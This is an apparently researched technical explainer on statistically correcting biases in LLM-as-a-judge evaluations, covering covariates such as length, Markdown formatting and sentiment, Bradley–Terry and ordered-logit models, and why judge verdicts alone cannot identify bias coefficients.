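# Correcting systematic bias in LLM-as-a-judge evaluations with covariates such as length, formatting and sentiment

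## What an LLM judge does and what its scores can be corrected toward

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two answers. The answers usually come from other language models, and the judge replaces the people who would otherwise evaluate them. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), judges now score most open-ended output in language-processing research. Their scores differ from human ratings, and part of the difference correlates with measurable features of the answer, such as its word count, the number of bold passages and how positive its tone is. Such a feature is called a covariate when a statistical model includes it as a variable. If the model estimates how far each covariate shifts the judge's scores, an analyst can reverse the shift, but must first decide what to correct the scores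 toward. Two targets are defensible, and they sometimes call for corrections in opposite directions.

### From a verdict to a number

LLM judges work in two main ways, which *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls scoring and pairwise comparison. In scoring, the judge receives one question and one answer and returns a rating, say from 0 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or declares a tie if the prompt allows it. Ye and colleagues relied mostly on comparison, because a judge with no reference answer has trouble giving an objective score.

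The grading scale also affects how closely judges agree with humans. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average judge and the average human, which reaches 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. So a judge's 7 out of 10 is not quite equivalent to 3.5 out of 5, and a correction fitted on one scale may not hold on another.

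A bare verdict gives no idea how close the call was, so most corrections start from a probability instead. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, the paper that introduced the Bridge model, obtain one in two ways:

- A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The analyst adds up the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each rating. This takes one call and gives exact values, but the judge has to answer without reasoning first. Once it has written out a line of reasoning, the probabilities depend on that particular line.
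- The judge reasons freely, and the analyst runs it many times and counts. Maia Polo and colleagues drew 50 samples per item. If 36 of the 50 choose answer A, the estimated probability is 0.72.

If all 50 choose A, the estimate is 1, which breaks the next step. The fix is to add a small constant such as 0.01 to each probability and rescale them to sum to one, which turns the 1 into 0.99.

That next step is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

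logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.72 this gives ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94, and for p = 0.50 it gives 0. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit back into a probability. Statisticians add effects on the logit scale because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Adding 0.5 logits raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises 0.95 only to 0.97.

The Bradley–Terry model applies this to contests. Each competitor has a strength, and the logit of "A beats B" is A's strength minus B's:

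logit P(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B)

With strengths of 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) = 0.69, so A wins about 69% of the time. The win probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing. Leaderboards usually use a larger scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) centres its ratings on 1000 and multiplies each strength by 400 / ln(10), so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the difference of 0.8 is a lead of 139 points.

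Ratings with more than two levels need the ordered logit. It assumes an unobserved continuous score Z, called the latent score, and thresholds that divide its scale into levels. For three levels and thresholds α₁ < α₂, the chance of the lowest level is σ(α₁ − Z), and the chance of the lowest or middle level is σ(α₂ − Z). With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a latent score of 0.5, the lowest level has probability σ(−1.5) = 0.18, the middle one has σ(0.5) − 0.18 = 0.44, and the highest has the remaining 0.38.

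The ordered logit can also model comparisons, with "B wins", "tie" and "A wins" as the three levels. If there are no ties and the one remaining threshold is zero, the probability that A wins is σ(Z), which is the Bradley–Terry model with Z as the difference in strength.

The human and the judge each have a latent score for the same answer, conventionally written Z^h for the human and Z^l for the judge, and each has its own thresholds for turning that score into a rating. A generous judge can have the same latent scores as the human but lower thresholds, so it gives too many fives, though still to the answers the human scores highest. A judge that favors long answers has the wrong latent scores, which moving the thresholds won't fix.

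### Error that averages away and error that stays

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, writes an evaluator's judgment as a sum of three parts on the logit scale:

judge's logit = true quality + bias × feature + noise

Averaging repeated judgments reduces noise, which changes with every judgment, but not bias, which stays the same whenever the same judge scores an answer with the same features. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0.4 and is 100 words longer than usual, the judge adds 0.3 for every extra 100 words, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. A single judgment could easily fall anywhere from −0.5 to 1.9. Averaging 36 judgments cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.6 / √36 = 0.1, but the average will be close to 0.7 rather than the true 0.4.

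Showing the two answers in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias toward whichever answer comes first. If first place is worth 0.2, an answer gains 0.2 in one order and loses 0.2 in the other. Averaging doesn't remove a bonus for length, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

Adding different judges helps to the extent that their biases differ. Arbuzov splits the bias into a part that all judges have in common, which passes through any average untouched, and a part that varies among them. If the varying parts correlate at ρ, then k judges remove that part of the bias about as well as

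k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve judges with ρ = 0.9 do the work of 12 / 10.9 = 1.1. Meanwhile their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's, so the panel looks far more reliable than its members while being nearly as biased.

Panels of LLM judges can reduce bias, but they don't remove the errors their members share. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that groups of three different judge models had 37.0% less mean bias than single judges on a sentiment task and 34.6% less on a toxicity task. Adding a fourth and fifth judge helped little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) attributes the limited benefit of juries to correlated errors. On one benchmark, error correlations were 0.944 to 0.972 for all-Qwen3 juries and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax juries. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent.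 Mukherjee and colleagues compared 42 judges with human raters in eight Indian languages and found that larger ensembles converged on what the judges had in common rather than on the human scores.

How much of the error in judge scores is bias and how much is noise depends on what one averages over. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a general conversation benchmark, and then had the same five judge the answers. Averaging over the 80 questions largely cancelled the random variation between questions and between repeated answers, but not the differences between judges. Those differences accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's benchmark score when one judge scored one answer per question, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Rotating the judges evenly over the questions cancels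 each one's average leniency or strictness relative to the panel, without extra judge calls. It can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, which Zhu and colleagues count as part of the quantity they estimate.

Ye and colleagues catalogued twelve biases in LLM judges. Several involve the text of the answer: judges can favour length, a certain emotional tone, or citations, including invented ones. Others come from the answer's context, such as its position, the name of a well-known model beside it, or a remark that 90% of people prefer it. Judges may also favour answers they wrote themselves. The text features are the natural candidates for covariates, although position and authorship can also be included as variables in a statistical model.

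Better judges show less of these biases but still have them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the small Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias also varied by model family, and warns that a remedy calibrated on one provider's model may not transfer to another's.

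Ye and colleagues tested for bias by having a language model alter an answer, for instance by lengthening it without adding content, and checking whether the judge's verdict changed. Most of these tests don't use human ratings, so a judge can fail the length test while agreeing exactly with people, if the added length would have changed their verdicts too.

### How closely judges agree with people

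An LLM judge's agreement with human raters varies so much by task that a single figure for "judge accuracy" is close to useless. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges on software-engineering material that several people had already rated. It compared each model's ratings with the median human rating, and each person's ratings with the median of the other people's. It measured agreement by Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.

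| What the raters scored | Held-out human | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a commit message explain why the code changed? | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Does it capture what changed? | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Content of summaries of Java code | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Fluency of the same summaries | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Conciseness of the same summaries | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
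| Readability of Java code | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.5's results range from 0.60 down to −0.01. The lowest is on conciseness, the criterion closest to length. The older GPT-4-turbo, the best judge in the original study of those summaries, scored 0.45 on conciseness with the same prompt.

Part of the spread comes from the tasks, since people also agree less about fluency than about content. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) relies on this explanation. Its judge correlated with the human consensus at 0.575 for image generation but only at 0.171 and 0.156 for two open-ended writing tasks, where the human raters also agreed less with one another.

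Mukherjee and colleagues have evidence that subjectivity doesn't fully explain the disagreement between LLM judges and humans. They kept the judges, items and raters fixed and varied only the criterion. On a criterion with checkable requirements, the correlation between judge and human was 0.418, or 88% of the correlation between two humans. On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, it was 0.207 and 0.239, only 58% and 66% of the human level. The judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. This pattern would be expected if the judges shared a systematic error, which a correction could target.

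These comparisons depend on whether "the human rating" is one rater's score or the average of several. An average is less noisy, so a judge's scores tend to agree with it more closely. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the same judges with the mean of three raters instead of with single raters, agreement rose from 0.418 to 0.519.

He and colleagues found a related problem with items that people dispute. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to agree with the human consensus more closely than humans did. A human rater tested in the judge's place showed an advantage of similar size, so the advantage came from how the items were selected.

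### Two targets for a correction

Anyone correcting a judge's scores first has to decide what the corrected score should estimate. It could estimate the rating that people would give, or the quality of the answer with the effect of its presentation removed. These targets differ if people have a length bias of their own, because removing the judge's length bias may then not bring its scores closer to human ratings.

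Suppose answer B is better than answer A in substance by 0.3 logits, but A is 100 words longer, and people reward that extra length by 0.5 logits. Their logit for preferring A is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so 55% of them choose A. A judge that weighs substance and length exactly as people do also gives A a probability of 0.55. Removing its length effect leaves a logit of −0.3 and a probability of 0.43, so the judge now picks B. The correction makes the judge right about which answer has the better substance, but it adds an error of 12 percentage points to a previously exact prediction of human ratings.

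Two coefficients distinguish these aims. The presentation coefficient, c, is how far one unit of a covariate moves the judge's verdict when true quality is fixed. The gap coefficient, γ, is how far one unit moves the judge's latent score away from the score that human preference implies. In the example, the judge and people give substance the same weight on the same scale, so γ is c minus the people's own coefficient of 0.5. The correction for each extra unit of length depends on the target as follows.

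| Judge's c | Gap γ | Correction toward human ratings | Correction toward presentation-free quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

In the last row, the judge rewards length, but less than people do, so the two corrections have opposite signs. Real judges have matched both the first and last rows of the table. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken-dialogue systems, reports a length bias of 12.9% in human raters and 17.3% in LLM judges. Correcting toward human ratings would mean subtracting roughly the 4-point difference, while removing the effect of length entirely would mean subtracting all 17 points. Maia Polo and colleagues found judges that undervalued length relative to people.

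The argument for correcting toward human ratings is that the judge is usually a substitute for them. Maia Polo and colleagues write that if the goal is alignment with humans, corrections have to be relative to human preferences, because removing the effect of a feature that both humans and the judge value can widen the gap between them. Human ratings can also be collected, so a user can hold some back, apply the correction and see whether the error went down. And people's preference for longer answers may be partly justified, since a longer answer may be more complete.

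The argument for removing the effect of presentation starts from cases where the goal is to measure something other than people's preferences. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe two imaginary models, one that writes correct code and accurate but terse answers, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted text. The second can rank higher if only votes are counted. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare two anonymous answers. Its style control adds length and formatting as covariates to the Bradley–Terry model, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval had already adjusted an LLM judge's results for length. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

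Human votes are associated with formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the competing models and other formatting. The figure was still 11.0% after also controlling for length and vocabulary. Human ratings are therefore a questionable standard for judging substance, and comparing LLM judges with them can hide the problem. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and judges may seem aligned only because similar biases affect both. In their 20 datasets, all the models correlated better with non-expert raters than with experts. They speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features.

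The second target is a problem because nobody observes it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length may be correlated with real quality in ways their regression can't separate. For example, a worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so adjusting for length also removes some of the quality. Zilinskas and colleagues' full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but their comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better.

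Style's influence on people is a good reason to choose human ratings carefully, but it doesn't by itself make the presentation-free target better. Any correction moves scores toward some reference, which the user has to specify. Maia Polo and colleagues stress that their model accepts whatever reference the user supplies, whether single ratings, a consensus of several raters or some other proxy. A user who distrusts casual voters can correct toward expert ratings, or toward human ratings of answers with the formatting stripped out. The presentation-free target can also have a stated reference if the user gives the judge the same content in two forms and treats any difference in score as the effect of form. Nobody can test a correction toward "true quality" without an account of how to recognise it.

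What the scores should be corrected toward usually depends on how they will be used. A company forecasting how customers will rate a chatbot needs to keep the customers' preference for bold text in the scores. A hospital checking whether the chatbot's medical advice is correct would do better to remove that preference, and better still to use ratings from doctors. Public leaderboards serve both kinds of readers, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that they publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

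## Choosing and measuring the covariates

A correction can only adjust for features that someone has measured. The Bridge study by Maia Polo and colleagues is a good example to follow because it started from 47 features of the answer and documents how each became a variable in the model. A program computed 38 of them directly from the text, and GPT-4o-mini scored the other nine.

### Features a program can compute

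| Family | Features in the Bridge study |
|---|---|
| Length | words, characters, sentences, words per sentence, characters per word |
| Vocabulary | number of different words, and that number divided by all words |
| Readability | Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch–Kincaid grade, Gunning Fog, SMOG |
| Markdown | bold words, italic words, headers, list items, presence of a code block |
| Layout and punctuation | paragraphs, words per paragraph, line breaks, question marks, exclamation marks |
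| Discourse markers | words that add ("furthermore"), contrast ("however"), give a cause ("therefore"), introduce an example or sum up ("overall") |
| Sentiment | two scores from VADER and two from TextBlob |

Chatbots write their formatting in Markdown, which is easy to count because a header is a line that starts with a hash sign and bold text sits between double asterisks. Most formatting and punctuation features come in two versions, a count and a density (the count per word). The count grows with the length of the answer, so it partly duplicates word count. Density avoids this overlap but is unstable in short answers, where one bold word out of five gives 0.2.

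Readability formulas combine sentence length and word length. Flesch Reading Ease is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

With 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, the Flesch score is 59.6, and higher scores mean easier text. The Flesch–Kincaid grade uses the same two ratios with the signs reversed and gives 9.9, roughly the tenth year of school. Both formulas assume ordinary prose, so the Flesch score of an answer full of code or tables can fall far outside the usual range of 0 to 100. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024), which adds covariates to the Bradley–Terry rating model, divides the Flesch score by 100 and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

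A generic list can miss covariates that matter in a particular task. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes with those of three LLM judges on 500 pairs of data-science reports. Humans and judges differed most in how often they chose the report with more figures or more pages. The difference was only 2.9 percentage points for word count and 1.6 for tables. The Bridge list also lacks expressions of uncertainty. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), earlier work by Lee and colleagues found that LLM judges penalise these expressions and people don't, so a count of words like "perhaps" and "might" is worth including where answers hedge a lot.

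Which covariates matter also depends on the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve biases and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more susceptible to attractive formatting (22.1%) than to length (11.2%), while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo was more susceptible to length (66.0%) than to formatting (41.1%).

### Measuring sentiment

VADER and TextBlob are lexicon tools, which look up words in a dictionary of emotional values. VADER's designers built it for social media posts. It adds up the values of the words it recognises, with adjustments for negation, intensifiers such as "very", capitals and exclamation marks, and then squeezes the sum s into the range from −1 to 1:

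compound score = s / √(s² + 15)

In VADER's lexicon, the word "great" has a value of 3.1, which on its own gives a compound score of 0.62. Ten such words give 0.99, however much neutral text surrounds them. A long, mildly cheerful answer can therefore score close to the maximum of 1, so the compound score partly measures length. VADER also reports the proportion of the text that is positive, which doesn't rise just because an answer is longer.

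TextBlob averages the polarity of the words in its lexicon, also from −1 to 1, and separately rates subjectivity from 0 to 1. Neither tool takes the subject of the text into account, so instructions for killing a failed process can count as negative.

The alternative is to have a model score the whole answer. Dekoninck and colleagues used one neural classifier for sentiment and another for formality, while Maia Polo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the emotional tone from 0 to 5. A model can use context and should handle the failed process example better, but nobody can check its score by hand.

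These sentiment measures are not interchangeable, so a finding that a judge "favours positive answers" means little without the name of the tool. In the Bridge study, VADER's two scores, TextBlob's polarity and GPT-4o-mini's rating did not correlate strongly enough for the clustering procedure described below to merge any of them. On BigGen Bench, a set of answers that people rated against detailed rubrics, the fitted coefficient for VADER's positive proportion had the opposite sign to those for VADER's compound score and GPT-4o-mini's rating.

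### Elaboration and padding

Even word count can measure the wrong thing. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built answers about the Moon from a bank of 12 true and 12 false statements. Each answer had six statements, and its quality was the number of true ones minus the number of false ones. The terse version only listed the statements, while the elaborated version added an authoritative-sounding but empty clause to each.

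GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair of equal quality, and always preferred markdown to plain text. But when Xu and colleagues lengthened an answer with obvious filler, the judge penalised it. They concluded that verbosity bias depends on apparent substance rather than raw length, and used a yes-or-no indicator of elaboration as their covariate.

Word count can't distinguish elaboration from filler. Suppose 60 words of elaboration raise the judge's logit by 1.0, while 60 words of filler lower it by 0.5. In data with equal amounts of both, a regression on word count gives an effect of about 0.25 per 60 words. Subtracting that effect leaves most of the bonus for elaboration and increases the penalty for filler.

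The indicator was available because Xu and colleagues wrote the answers themselves. On existing datasets they had to use word count. A possible substitute is the number of words per distinct claim, but counting claims usually takes another language model, which makes its own mistakes.

### Covariates scored by another model

In the Bridge study, GPT-4o-mini rated coherence, clarity, conciseness, creativity, consistency, engagement, fluency, appropriateness and sentiment, each from 0 to 5. To get a stable score, Maia Polo and colleagues averaged the 20 most probable outputs, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the model assigns a probability of 60% to a 4, 30% to a 5 and 10% to a 3, the score is 4.2. The prompt included the answer but not the question, so the conciseness rating couldn't account for how much the question required.

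GPT-4o-mini was also one of the six judges in the study. If a model makes the same mistake as scorer and as judge, the covariate contains part of the error that it should explain. Suppose clarity has no effect on people or on the judge, and the judge's latent score is the human score plus an error, Z^l = Z^h + e. The scorer makes the same error, so its clarity rating X is true clarity plus e. If Z^h, e and true clarity are independent and each has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of the human score is

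Z^h ≈ 0.67 Z^l − 0.33 X

In Bridge's model, where Z^l = βZ^h + γX, this corresponds to β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5. The judge seems to overvalue clarity, though clarity doesn't affect its scores. Including X still raises the explained variance in human scores from 50% to 67%, because X is correlated with the judge's error. Shared error is therefore mainly a problem for identifying what the judge is biased toward, and less so for predicting human scores.

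Maia Polo and colleagues did not measure how much error their scorer and judges shared. Using a scorer from a different model family should reduce the shared error but not eliminate it, since different models' errors also correlate. It is safer to use a computed feature where one exists, and otherwise to compare the scorer's ratings with human ratings of the same quality on a sample of the answers.

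Some scored features, such as factual accuracy, are part of quality itself. Accuracy can still be a covariate when the target is human ratings, since the judge may weight it differently than people do. When the target is quality without presentation, subtracting the effect of accuracy would remove what the analyst wants to measure. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote a scoring prompt for factuality, but none of their final covariates includes it.

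One way to sort candidate covariates is to ask whether an editor could change the feature without changing what the answer claims. Bold text and empty elaboration pass this test, but factual accuracy does not. Changing the length may or may not change the claims. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, Xu and colleagues found that longer summaries had higher human scores.

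### Correlated features

For pairwise data, each covariate is the difference between the two answers. Maia Polo and colleagues subtract the first answer's value from the second's because the highest level of their outcome means the second answer wins. If the first answer has 180 words, four of them bold, and the second has 250 words, one of them bold, the covariates are +70 and −3. If a model predicts the probability that the first answer wins, the subtraction should be reversed.

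Many of these features rise and fall together: longer answers have more sentences, more paragraphs and more different words. If two covariates have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − r²)

When two covariates, such as word count and sentence count, have a correlation of r = 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 5.3. Only 19% of the variation in each covariate is independent of the other, and only that part helps to separate their effects. As a result, 500 human labels give about as much information on each coefficient as 95 would with uncorrelated covariates, and the standard errors are 2.3 times as large. If the true coefficients are 0.3 for word count and 0.1 for sentence count, one sample might give estimates of 0.7 and −0.3, and the next −0.1 and 0.5.

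The coefficients in all three pairs add up to 0.4, and the data determine that sum well. Predictions remain nearly as accurate as long as word and sentence counts stay strongly correlated in new data, but the separate coefficients are close to meaningless.

Maia Polo and colleagues dealt with this by merging similar features:

1. Standardise each feature, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
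2. Define the distance between two features as 1 minus their correlation, and group the closest ones. The method, complete linkage, takes the distance between two groups to be that of their least similar members.
3. Replace each group with its first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variation. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, this is simply their rescaled sum, and it keeps 95% of their variation.
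4. If any two components still correlate above 0.7, reduce the number of groups by one and repeat.
5. Standardise the final components.

Clustering the covariates left 31 on BigGen Bench and 37 on the pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena. On both, the counts of words, characters, sentences and distinct words merged into one covariate for text length. Other groups differed between the datasets. For example, coherence, clarity, consistency, fluency and appropriateness formed a single group on BigGen Bench, but coherence and consistency were each separate on Chatbot Arena. The clustering therefore has to be redone for each dataset.

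The correlation threshold of 0.7 keeps the variance inflation from any one other covariate below about 2. Several covariates together can still cause more, so the general formula replaces r² with the R² from regressing one covariate on all the others.

The procedure treats strongly negatively correlated covariates as unrelated, because it defines distance as 1 minus the correlation, so a correlation of −0.9 gives a distance of 1.9. The published pseudocode also checks only for high positive correlations before it stops. As a result, Flesch Reading Ease and the grade-level formulas went into the model separately, although they should be strongly negatively correlated. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge on BigGen Bench, the coefficient of 0.45 for Reading Ease was not statistically significant, while the coefficient of 0.22 for code blocks was. Collinearity would explain this pattern. Defining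 distance as 1 minus the absolute correlation would fix the problem.

After standardisation, a coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the covariate. If word-count differences average zero with a standard deviation of 140, an answer that is 70 words longer counts as 0.5. Applying the correction to new answers requires the original means, standard deviations and component weights, because recomputing them would change the unit.

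### Diminishing returns and task types

A hundred extra words probably affect a judge's verdict more when the other answer has 100 words than when it has 1,000. Dekoninck and colleagues allow for this by using the base-10 logarithm of length, so going from 100 to 200 words adds 0.30, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 adds only 0.04. They have to take the logarithm of each length before subtracting, so that the covariate depends on the ratio of the two lengths. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the hyperbolic tangent instead, which levels off completely.

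Another option is to add the square of a covariate as a second variable. Maia Polo and colleagues simulated the effect of omitting it by adding a squared term to the judge's latent score and then fitting their usual linear model. With a moderate distortion (a weight of 0.5 on the square), the average error in γ only rose from 0.014 to 0.017, but the average error in the predicted human probabilities rose from 0.002 to 0.045. The result for γ is probably optimistic because the simulated covariates were symmetric around zero, which makes a covariate uncorrelated with its own square. Word counts are skewed, so the linear coefficient would absorb part of a missing squared term.

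The effect of a covariate can also depend on the task. An interaction term, the product of the covariate and an indicator for the task, allows for this:

γ₁ × length + γ₂ × length × technical

Here "technical" is 1 for technical questions and 0 for others. With γ₁ = 0.4 and γ₂ = −0.3, the length effect is 0.4 on non-technical questions and 0.1 on technical ones.

Xu and colleagues found evidence that such differences can be large. They had GPT-4o-mini judge LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. In an adversarial part of the set, where the worse answer is superficially attractive, the judge chose the longer answer in 40% of pairs, but the longer answer was better in only 13%. In the natural part, the judge chose the longer answer in 55% of pairs, and it was better in 56%. A single length coefficient for the whole set would correct the adversarial part too little and the natural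 part too much.

Interactions between covariates and tasks need more labels, because the effect has to be estimated separately for each task. When Maia Polo and colleagues fitted their model separately to technical and non-technical questions, no gap on the technical questions remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but they note that the smaller sample also made a gap harder to detect.

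### Finding covariates automatically

Lists written by hand contain only the biases that researchers already suspect. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) uses a language model to search for more. It starts with seven known biases and rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of them, for instance by making it longer. The judge then picks the better answer and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, uses these explanations to propose new biases. *BiasScope* tests each proposed bias on JudgeBench, whose pairs have objectively correct answers. If rewriting the wrong answers to exploit the bias raises the judge's error rate, the method adds that bias to the list for the next round.

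This produced between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B), including a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. The rewritten answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. But a proposed bias counts if it raises the error rate at all, so one with no real effect could pass about half the time. Like most of the tests by Ye and colleagues, this one doesn't use human ratings, so it can't rule out that people share the bias. A label such as "novelty bias" also can't serve as a covariate until someone measures novelty, probably with another model.

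*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares the preferences of LLM judges with those of people. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses data as a small number of active features, on the differences between paired answers. Eighteen of the features had reliable descriptions. For each of these, the paper uses logistic regression to estimate how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length and the other features constant. It does this separately for human and judge verdicts. Features whose estimated effects differ greatly between the two are good candidates for covariates. They may not carry over to other domains, since judges and humans agreed on roughly 70% of the combined data but only about 30% of pairs from Reddit's legal and academic advice forums.

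Covariates can also come from a judge's internal activations. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the activations of two judges as they rated summaries. In seven of eight cases, simple models using a few dozen of these features predicted expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did. The method needs a judge with public weights, and the paper recommends it for diagnosing a judge rather than replacing its scores.

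The number of human labels limits how many of these features a correction can use. Maia Polo and colleagues say that text embeddings, which represent text as long lists of numbers, could serve as covariates given enough training data, but they see no clear advantage so far. They left covariates out of their experiments with 20 to 320 labels because covariates can be hard to use with so little data.

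## When the data can separate quality from the judge's bias

One way to correct for bias is to add the measured covariates to a Bradley–Terry model of the judge's verdicts, estimate their effects and subtract them. This can't work if the model also gives every answer its own unknown quality. Xu and colleagues prove that a judge biased toward elaborate answers can produce exactly the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if the elaborate answers were better, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Separating quality from bias requires other information, such as human ratings or the same content in two forms.

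### Why the verdicts alone are not enough

The model adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. When the judge sees answer A first and answer B second,

logit P(A beats B) = θ(A) − θ(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)) + κ

Here θ is the quality of an answer, x is its covariate, c is the presentation coefficient and κ (kappa) is the bonus for appearing first. Let κ be zero for now, and let x be 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one.

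Suppose A is terse with a quality of 1, B is elaborated with a quality of 0.5, and c is 1. The logit is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so A wins 38% of the time. Now suppose that the judge has no bias at all (c = 0) and B's quality is 1.5. The logit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and A again wins 38% of the time. Other values of c fit just as well:

| c | Quality of A | Quality of B | Probability that A wins | Better answer |
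|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.38 | B |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | A |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 | A |

The same trade works for any set of answers. Take any number δ, add δx to the quality of every answer and subtract δ from c. The logit becomes

(θ(A) + δx(A)) − (θ(B) + δx(B)) + (c − δ) × (x(A) − x(B))

and every term with δ cancels. Adding more answers doesn't help, because each one brings its own unknown quality. The verdicts determine only the sum φ = θ + cx, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. In every row of the table it is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

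A parameter is identified if enough data of the given kind would determine its value uniquely. In this model, φ is identified up to a constant added to every answer's φ, but c and θ are not identified.

The problem also shows up in the design matrix, the table of numbers that goes into the regression, with a row for each comparison and a column for each parameter. In the quality columns, a row has 1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for all others. The column for c contains x(A) − x(B), which is 1 if only the first answer is elaborated, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the quality columns of all the elaborated answers gives the same numbers, so the column for c is redundant. With 30 answers, the matrix has 32 columns (30 qualities, c and κ) but a rank of only 30, which means that two columns can be computed from the others. One of these two redundancies is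 harmless, since adding a constant to every quality never changes a Bradley–Terry model's predictions. The other prevents the regression from separating quality from bias, because raising c and lowering the quality of every elaborated answer by the same amount also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Xu and colleagues also used the profile likelihood to measure how well real verdicts determine c. They fixed c at a range of values, refitted all the other parameters each time, and recorded how well the model fit. Fit is measured in nats, and a difference of 1 nat means that the data are e ≈ 2.7 times as probable under one value of c as under the other. If the data are informative about c, the fit peaks at the best estimate. Across 48 pools of answers and four judges, moving c by up to 1 in either direction changed the fit by 0.0000 nats in every pool, including the largest ones, which had 6,320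 comparisons, 26 times as many as the smallest.

The algebra guarantees a flat profile, so the experiment mainly confirms that this holds for real verdicts. The test is only meaningful if the qualities are refitted whenever c changes, because they shift to compensate. An earlier version held them fixed and found a large drop in fit, which wrongly suggested that the data were informative.

Economists and psychometricians have known for decades that giving each person or firm in a dataset its own free effect makes it impossible to estimate the effect of anything that never changes for that person or firm. Xu and colleagues present their result as applying this to LLM judges, where analysts report bias coefficients as if the judges' verdicts were enough to determine them.

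### Where a Bayesian estimate comes from

A Bayesian fit of the same model still returns a single value of c, without warning. It combines the verdicts with a prior, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before seeing any data. All rows of the table above fit the verdicts equally well, so the fit returns the combination that is most probable under the prior. A ridge penalty, which keeps coefficients small, has the same effect.

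Xu and colleagues use normal priors centred on zero, with variance 1/λ for each quality and τ² for c. For N answers, the estimate is then

c = Cov(φ, x) / (Var(x) + 1/(λNτ²))

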